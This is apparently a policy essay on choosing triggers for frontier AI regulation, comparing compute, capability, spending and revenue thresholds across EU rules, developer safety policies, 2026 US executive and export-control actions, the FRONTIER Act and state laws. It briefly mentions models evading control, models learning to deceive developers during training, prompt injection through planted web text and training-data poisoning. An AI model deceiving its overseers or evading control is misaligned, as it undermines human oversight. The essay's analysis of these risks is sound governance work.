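Only some of these criteria concern capability. Parameters, data and compute are inputs to training, and the last two criteria concern how widely people use the model. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is narrower than the compute one because it establishes only one criterion, which the Commission weighs with the rest. It also makes designation more likely for models from companies that already have many customers, so company size can matter a little even though the test is formally about the model.

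There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power on a model below the threshold. A small reasoning model like OpenAI's o3-mini would be a natural candidate, but designating it would achieve little because OpenAI already has duties for its larger models. The power matters most when a company's only strong model is small. Such a company has no duty to notify the Commission, so the AI Office would have to find the model itself or hear about it from the scientific panel.

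### Developers' own thresholds

The most detailed capability thresholds are ones that developers wrote for themselves. Koessler and colleagues counted three companies that had published such policies by 2024: Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). Each policy lists abilities that would make a model too risky without extra protection, mostly involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and acting autonomously. A developer whose model reaches a threshold is supposed to have matching safeguards in place before going further. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

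Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. That can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model can't access it. It can also make a company guard against one danger much more carefully than another of the same size. A more basic weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the policy.

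Legislators can make these promises binding without writing capability thresholds themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Each framework would have to identify the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Compute and company size would determine who must have a framework, and the framework's capability thresholds would determine what the developer must do about a particular model. A developer that broke its own framework could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's law already puts a similar duty on large frontier developers.

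This approach spares legislators from having to agree on a biology test that might be obsolete in a year, and it uses the knowledge of the people who understand the models best. It also rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises little has few promises to break. To limit this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, make developers publish their reasons for any major change within 30 days, and require an outside auditor to check compliance every year. But the auditor would check only whether the company followed its framework. Only the very largest developers, the bill's top tier, would have to get an independent judgement of whether the framework is good enough.

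### A classified threshold in Washington

While Congress considered bills, the executive branch began using capability as a trigger. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The agencies must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The definition doesn't include compute, revenue or user numbers.

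The order imposes no compulsory duties on developers whose models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help officials choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A draft from May had a longer review period. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one version allowed up to 90 days, while some of the companies preferred about 14. Trump postponed signing the draft because he thought it "could've been a blocker".

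*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but that the White House would not reveal what was in it or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. One plausible reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret is that developers could otherwise train their models to score well or badly on it. But secrecy also means that developers can't work out whether their models are covered, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

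The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes the review as covering only closed models, which developers keep on servers they own or rent. If so, the trigger depends on how a model is released as well as what it can do. An open model with the same hacking skills would be exempt, even though its developer could not recall it once people had downloaded the weights.

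The government took its toughest action that summer without using the new order. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to an Amazon researcher's warning about the jailbreak, which Amazon's chief executive passed on to officials. Hoefer mentions a single-source report of another possible reason, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this concern with it.

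Lutnick relied on export-control law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

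On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The models had been offline for nearly three weeks.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in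 a memo to staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in early July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI also said its cooperation was voluntary. That seems legally right, but the company agreed while its main rival's best models were under a government order, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

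In both cases officials were reacting to what the models could do, and there is no sign that they considered compute or revenue. But neither company could have looked up beforehand which abilities would cause trouble or what evidence would resolve it. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can become a rule that nobody proposed or debated. Export-control law offers a more orderly route. Mondaq explains that the department could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish a control for every model that meets them. Developers would then have a capability threshold they could check in advance.

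### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

When Anthropic objected to the June letter, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in statute. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act attempts to create such a process. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

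This power would apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue or spending. The bill puts developers into tiers by size for most other purposes, but a start-up whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train could receive the same emergency order as Google. The Secretary could not use section 8 against a dangerous model below that threshold, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. As a partial exception, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so a company could not get around it by distilling the restricted model into a small one.

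The process has two stages. If the danger seems urgent, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for notice and a fix, the Secretary can skip them but must explain why in writing. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. In the meantime the developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the current facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

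These rules would fix several faults of the June episode, since the developer would learn the reasons for an order and how to end it. But they would not end arguments over measurement. Before making a finding, officials must apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing the danger. However, section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a provisional order can go ahead without an assessment. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales over a disputed test before a judge looked at the evidence.

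Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It is uncertain whether this limit would have prevented the letter to Anthropic, because the letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. A competing proposal, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would give similar emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security and require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down.

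The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the Secretary stop a small developer's model as readily as a large developer's, but the Act's reporting requirements vary with size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or a loss of control. Only large ones would also have to report catastrophic risks arising from their models, including models they use internally. The very largest would have licensed outside verifiers, who could access their records at any time and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would therefore be much less likely to find out in time that a small developer's model needed to be stopped.

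## Why regulate the company instead of the model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company that builds a model, whereas compute and capability thresholds are based on the model itself. They recommend, first, that a company's own characteristics should decide whether the law covers it and, second, that its duties should extend to everything it does that could create serious new risks, including activities that have little to do with any particular model. They leave open what those duties should be, mentioning options from regular disclosures to the licensing and constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

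The sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large, varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person. A new company with a $2 billion budget for this research would have duties from its first year, before it had trained anything. A hospital chain that pays to use someone else's model would have no duties under the statute. A carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software would also be exempt, because that software has only one job.

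Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording as an illustration. Legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute. They could also set a test for each kind of spending and cover companies that meet either test, or only those that meet both. A law could also combine a model trigger with company-wide duties, for example by covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations or $100 million worth of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this combination a sensible intermediate step, with many of the benefits they want and some of the problems of compute thresholds.

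### Risks from how a company behaves

Many of the dangers that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan come from a company's conduct. If a developer guards a valuable training method badly, a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models, even if the developer handled its own models impeccably. A developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent sabotage.

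Models can be dangerous in combination, too. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each model alone might reveal little to worry about, but the two could be dangerous together. Whether anyone connects them depends on the company's security and its rules for internal use.

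Other writers also discuss internal use. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers often run their most capable models internally before any release, while most product rules apply only at release. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among its many co-authors, so the paper is not fully independent support, but the other authors come from more than twenty organisations.

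The premise is persuasive, but it mainly supports broad duties, which legislators can also attach to a compute threshold. A small company can leak a training method as easily as a large one. If conduct is the problem, exempting small companies needs further justification.

The case for a company trigger is stronger when a developer's strength lies in many small models. Developers increasingly build systems in which dozens or hundreds of models split up a task and work in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train. A spending trigger would cover the company even if every model fell below a compute threshold.

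Company-wide duties also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety disclosure for each new model, officials have to decide whether a fine-tuned version, or an old model with new software around it, needs one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would also disclose major decisions that were likely to add substantial capability or risk, whatever the company called them. Officials would still have to judge what counts as "major", but they would be arguing about danger, which the law is meant to address.

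### Do companies really change more slowly?

The case for a company trigger depends more on stability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers update their models almost weekly and that researchers are working on models that learn continuously. He expects the corporation to go out of fashion much more slowly than "the model". Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the leading companies and their spending will change more slowly than the technology, and that legislators without AI expertise will find those changes easier to follow.

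This is probably right about which companies are at the frontier, although DeepSeek's sudden prominence shows that newcomers can reach it quickly. The dollar figure is less convincing. A fixed spending threshold will cover companies far from the frontier if ordinary AI projects become more expensive, and it will miss companies building dangerous models if better methods make those models cheaper.

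The FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives includes a spending threshold, which an official would review at least every two years in light of inflation, development costs and improvements in algorithms and hardware. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest reviewing cost and compute thresholds more often, perhaps every three or six months. As with the bill's compute threshold, the official could raise the spending threshold but not lower it. Raising it would help if the law starts covering harmless companies, but if dangerous models get cheaper to develop, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it.

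### Counting the money

Spending seems easier to measure than compute because companies already keep accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that proxies such as revenue and expenditure are often easier to administer than direct measures of capability, and more predictable for companies. But Bommasani and colleagues think that monetary cost is hard to compare across developers, and that compute may still be the best measure of what goes into a model.

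DeepSeek's V3 model shows how much a model's development cost can depend on what accountants include. The company reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model whose output DeepSeek used to improve V3. They would count all the technical work that went into a project, including failed branches and the training of any "teacher" model.

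Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids much of this problem because it counts a company's total annual spending across all its models. A developer gains nothing by moving costs from one model to another, so the trigger is harder to manipulate than a threshold on the cost of a single model, like the $100 million condition in SB 1047.

Chips are harder to account for. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that it expects to last five years. If the law counts the whole purchase when the company pays, the company is far above a $1 billion annual threshold. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, only $600 million counts each year and the company is below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text does not specify a method. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred" regardless of how a company treats them in its financial reports or tax returns, and it adds up 36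 months of spending, so the timing of one purchase matters less.

But the company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and the bill counts only spending attributable to development and related work. If the company uses the chips half the time for each, perhaps $1.5 billion of the purchase should count, and someone has to check that the company reports the split honestly.

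Lawmakers must also decide whether safety work counts toward a threshold. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold doesn't discourage them. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the threshold would have a small incentive to test less. But if safety work were left out, developers could relabel ordinary improvements as safety. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised report with a justification that auditors can check. Neither rule would change whether the law covers companies that spend many billions a year.

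Spending also isn't always proportional to compute. Paying experts to write training data costs a lot of money and uses almost no compute, while generating the same amount of text with a model costs little and uses a lot of compute. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would be enough to bring a developer under the law. If a law applies only to developers that exceed both thresholds, a developer can avoid it by reducing whichever is easier to cut.

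### Affiliates, joint ventures and conglomerates

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect critics to say that a company could split itself into several smaller ones, each spending less than $1 billion. They reply that American law has long had ways to deal with this. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal identity and hold its owners liable, labour law can treat linked businesses as a single employer, and banking rules take common control into account. They also think evasion would be unusually obvious here because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

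The FRONTIER Act adds the spending of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. As introduced, its definition of an affiliate covers companies connected by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

Joint ventures are harder to cover with a test of control, because they may have no controlling company. If two independent companies each put $600 million a year into developing one model, neither passes a $1 billion threshold, even though the project's total is $1.2 billion. Casper and colleagues would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, and so count the full amount. They admit that detailed standards would still have to deal with looser collaborations, such as crowdsourced projects. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention covering related entities "acting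 in concert", but their sample text doesn't define the phrase.

Some companies are large for reasons unrelated to AI. The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, written while California's current law was still a bill, cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. These included banks, hospital systems and retailers. The bill's compute threshold exempted companies with no frontier model, but the post raises the concern that counting company-wide revenue could discourage a large company from building one, since it would take on duties that a smaller company doing the same work would avoid.

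A threshold based on AI spending would reflect the scale of a company's AI work much better than one based on total revenue. Aramco is one of the few companies believed to have trained a model above the EU's compute threshold, but its revenue comes from oil and doesn't indicate how much AI work it does. Its research spending on general-purpose models would be a far better measure. Legislators would still have to decide which parts of such a company the duties cover. For example, a vetting requirement could sensibly apply to everyone with access to a powerful model without extending to oil rig workers.

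### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the United States already regulates much of finance and insurance by the type and size of the company. A bank's duties grow with its assets, for example. Drug rules, by contrast, apply first to each drug, whoever makes it.

They attribute the difference to how the risks arise. Developing a drug takes a long time, and the process changes little from one year to the next. Once a company has made a pill properly and shipped it, nothing the company does later will normally make that pill more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

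A developer that runs a model for its customers resembles the bank because it keeps changing its system and attackers keep looking for weaknesses. They may find new jailbreaks, plant text on a web page that tricks an AI agent into revealing a user's private data, or slip material into the training data that makes the model misbehave later. An approval given on release day would be weak evidence that the system could resist such attacks a year later.

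The comparison with banks is weaker for open models. A developer that has published a model's weights often cannot monitor how people use it and cannot take it back. In this respect the model is closer to the shipped pill, although users can modify it to be more dangerous. A check before release matters more for open models because it may be the last chance to prevent harm.

Some researchers favour a system closer to drug approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines one in which developers of the highest-risk models would need approval before development and again before deployment. It concludes that such checks fit the way companies build frontier models, but also describes serious obstacles. The proposal predates most reasoning models, and frequent updates make it harder to say what an approval covers. A regulator could require approval only for major training runs and releases, but would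 then need to define "major", much as it would under Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure rule. Officials could also combine the two approaches by supervising a company continuously and requiring approval for its riskiest models.

Finance also shows that regulating by company is contested. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, can designate a financial company that isn't a bank for supervision by the Federal Reserve. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose looking first at risky activities across the market. It would designate a company only if that approach did not adequately address the risk. Mehta sees the council's changes of direction as evidence that even mature systems for designating companies depend on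 who is in power. The proposal weakens the suggestion that finance regulators have settled on companies as the natural target, although it did not concern banks, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that finance combines company rules with rules on particular products.

### Where the bank analogy breaks down

A large bank owes money to many people and businesses that may fail if it collapses, so its assets are a fairly direct measure of how much damage it could do. Research spending is a much poorer measure of the harm an AI company could cause. If a ten-person laboratory built a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

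Mehta's attempt to carry bank regulation over to AI shows the problem in detail. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta would similarly require more testing and stricter controls for models with a higher "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A measures how autonomously the model can act, and R measures how many users and other systems it can affect. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry for A and the most widely used for R. If two models both have C = 10^26 and A = 0.5, but R is 0.8 for the first and 0.01 for the second, the first scores 4 × 10^25 and the second scores 5 × 10^23, which is 80 times lower.

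Scoring a model partly by how widely it is used makes sense if the worry is that a popular model might malfunction. It makes much less sense for the small laboratory's pathogen model, which would get a low score because hardly anyone uses it. Mehta partly corrects for this by taking the model's abilities into account. The proposal sets a minimum value of R for models above a capability threshold and tightens controls immediately if a test finds dangerous capabilities. Mehta would also create a category called "Systemically Important AI Institution", based on a laboratory's capabilities, its concentration of compute, or how much other businesses depend on it. Although this closely copies bank regulation, it does not rely on revenue or spending.

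The bank analogy works best for risks from dependence. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. A successful attack on it could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe. But the natural trigger for regulating this risk is how many people and organisations rely on the system. Financial regulators already take this approach to technology suppliers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that regimes for critical suppliers consider how important a service is, how hard it would be to replace, and how many institutions rely on it. An AI model that many banks shared would meet those criteria, whatever its developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that frontier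 companies are likely to build the most widely used systems anyway. That is plausible, but it makes spending a proxy for use, just as compute is a proxy for capability.

### Small developers and cheap training

A high spending threshold is meant to exempt small developers. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for tying coverage to substantial research spending so that smaller innovators could avoid needless red tape. Unlike a compute threshold, a spending threshold would not start to cover small developers just because computing got cheaper.

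*More on SB 53* objects that a powerful model is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. It argues that legislators who fear powerful models therefore have no safety reason to exempt some of their developers. The post doesn't call for stricter rules on start-ups, since it considers the risks small and the law too costly for companies of any size. California's legislators partly conceded the objection in the bill's findings, which acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary.

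By Ball's own estimates, this future could come quickly. In early 2025, Ball expected any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, because algorithms were improving and computing costs were falling. If one company spent $1 billion to reach a new capability, another could reach it for about $100 million a year later, and a third for $10 million the year after that. Neither of the later companies would come close to the sample trigger. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In its theoretical model, each increase in scale brings a smaller benefit, so the advantage of very large AI models over "meek" ones shrinks, and developers with little money or compute eventually gain access to frontier capabilities.

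Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about accounting tricks. They answer in part that the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public understand the risks. New dangers are likely to appear first at the most advanced companies. Scrutinizing those companies closely would give officials what Ball calls a "preview" of abilities that many others will soon have, and time to prepare. On Ball's figures, officials would have about a year before the cost fell tenfold. The warning would be valuable, but it would not make the companies that follow test their models or protect those models from theft.

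Regulating the largest companies would also fail if the danger first appeared elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data could have dangerous abilities despite poor scores on general tests, and suggests that legislators could add separate triggers for specific risks. A small laboratory's specialised biology model is a plausible example. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems from both their proposal and their definition of covered research, so such a laboratory would be exempt even if it spent $1 billion.

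If dangerous capabilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan think company-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough. The most advanced developers would still face distinctive risks, such as models that learn to deceive them during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for other developers. A second set of company rules might work while the number of risky developers was manageable. After that, governments might consider strict limits on who could possess or use powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

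In a note, they also say it might be reasonable to impose some duties on any developer, whatever its size, whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. They would want legislators to write such a rule cautiously, given the disputes over how to measure capabilities.

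## How do current laws combine model power and company size?

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, as an intermediate step, that one powerful model could bring a whole company under the law. American legislators have mostly chosen instead to cover any developer that trains a very large model, with its revenue determining how many duties it has.

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same design, so a developer that knows its tier in one state largely knows it in the other two.

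### Compute first, then revenue

California's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, start with the "foundation model", a model trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer.

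A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning someone else's frontier model therefore shouldn't count as one, even though the resulting model took more than that in total.

In the second step, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines affiliates as those under common control, directly or indirectly, so a conglomerate's revenue counts toward the total for a ten-person laboratory inside it. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large in 2027, however many models it releases in the meantime.

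The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The duties divide roughly as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | California (since January 2026) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
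| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File details of ownership and business with the state | Large ones only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor | Large ones only | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | Depends on the law | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

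The lower tier's duties are light. In California, an ordinary frontier developer can limit its report to basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might have nothing to report if a foreign government copied its weights.

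Large developers have more of the duties that would alert officials to danger. They must update their framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk (ZwillGen, 2025). The framework must cover how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects the model's weights, and decides whether to use a model internally or release it.

California's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face that fine. Both how much a developer must do and whether the state can fine it for falling short therefore depend on its revenue.

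Illinois goes furthest because it requires an outside audit. The other two states rely mainly on what a large developer publishes or reports about itself, and on what whistleblowers and investigators find. An auditor with access to internal records might notice that a company skipped a safety test it had promised. But the Illinois law does not license or supervise the auditors, so the value of an audit will depend largely on whom the company hires.

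### How the second test moved from the model to the company

The final version of SB 1047 also had two tests, 10^26 operations and a $100 million training cost, but both concerned the model. A start-up that had raised enough money to train such a model would have had the same duties as Google. Those duties were heavier than any in SB 53 and included keeping the ability to shut the model down completely and hiring an outside auditor every year.

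In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. SB 53 doesn't really answer that objection, since it keeps the compute threshold. It instead cuts back the duties and reserves most of them for companies with high revenue.

An early draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a safety framework under the draft, but doesn't need one under the statute. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments of 5 September 2025 created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it.

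New York started with a test based on spending. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute across all their frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train. It also counted any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

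The distillation clause addressed a known weakness of compute thresholds, but it would have covered few additional companies. A firm that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would still have been far below the $100 million needed for coverage. The clause would mostly have made companies already covered apply their safety rules to their small models too.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's. The amendments replaced the compute-cost test and the distillation clause with the $500 million revenue threshold, so the test is now how much a company sells rather than how much it spends on AI. This simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion training frontier models but had little revenue would have had all the duties in the original act,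 but has only the basic ones under the amended version.

Utah's failed HB 286 combined the 10^26-operation training threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. This user threshold is sensible because the danger to children depends on how many of them use the chatbot and has little to do with how many operations went into training it. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

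### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, keeps the state laws' compute threshold but has two size tiers above it. (The text released by the U.S. House of Representatives prints the threshold as ten *times* 26, which would cover anything trained with more than 260 operations. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the intended figure, 10^26.)

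A developer falls into a size tier only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. Over the previous 36 months, a large frontier developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

These thresholds are three-year totals, so they are lower than they look. The large tier requires average AI spending of about $333 million a year, a third of the $1 billion a year in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. The very large tier requires about $3.3 billion a year. The large tier also requires average revenue of only $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's threshold. Hardly any company that spends $1 billion on AI and has a product on the market would earn less than that. Spending therefore mostly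 determines which companies fall in the large tier, and the revenue test mainly exempts laboratories that sell almost nothing.

Developers would have to recalculate their spending on the first day of every month. If a company spent $200 million, $300 million and then $600 million in successive years, its combined spending would pass $1 billion during the third year. It would then have to publish its framework within 90 days or within a year of the bill becoming law, whichever was later.

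Each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released a new or substantially modified model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and comply with the bill's emergency orders. The transparency report covers risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but an ordinary frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so its report could lawfully contain little more than a product description.

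The bill improves on the state laws in one respect, because it would count stolen weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. Officials could then hear about a near miss in time to act on it.

A large developer would need a framework and a yearly audit of whether it had followed it. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

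Large developers would also have to register. They could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without a current filing, and would face a $10,000 fine for each day of violation. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owned 5% or more of it. The government would publish the list of registered companies, so outsiders could see which ones had placed themselves in the upper tiers. But outsiders would not see the companies' spending figures, so it would be hard for them to spot a company that should have registered but hadn't.

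The rules for the very large tier come closest to bank supervision. A government-licensed organisation would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months. It would check whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of risk reduction, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any faults. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident.

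Weighing a model's risks against its benefits is much more demanding than checking whether a company kept its promises, and harder to do consistently. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about the chance that a model helps someone cause an epidemic, or about how much its benefits to medical research are worth. The bill would license assessors and set minimum requirements for their work, which should help, but it doesn't provide a method for weighing risks against benefits.

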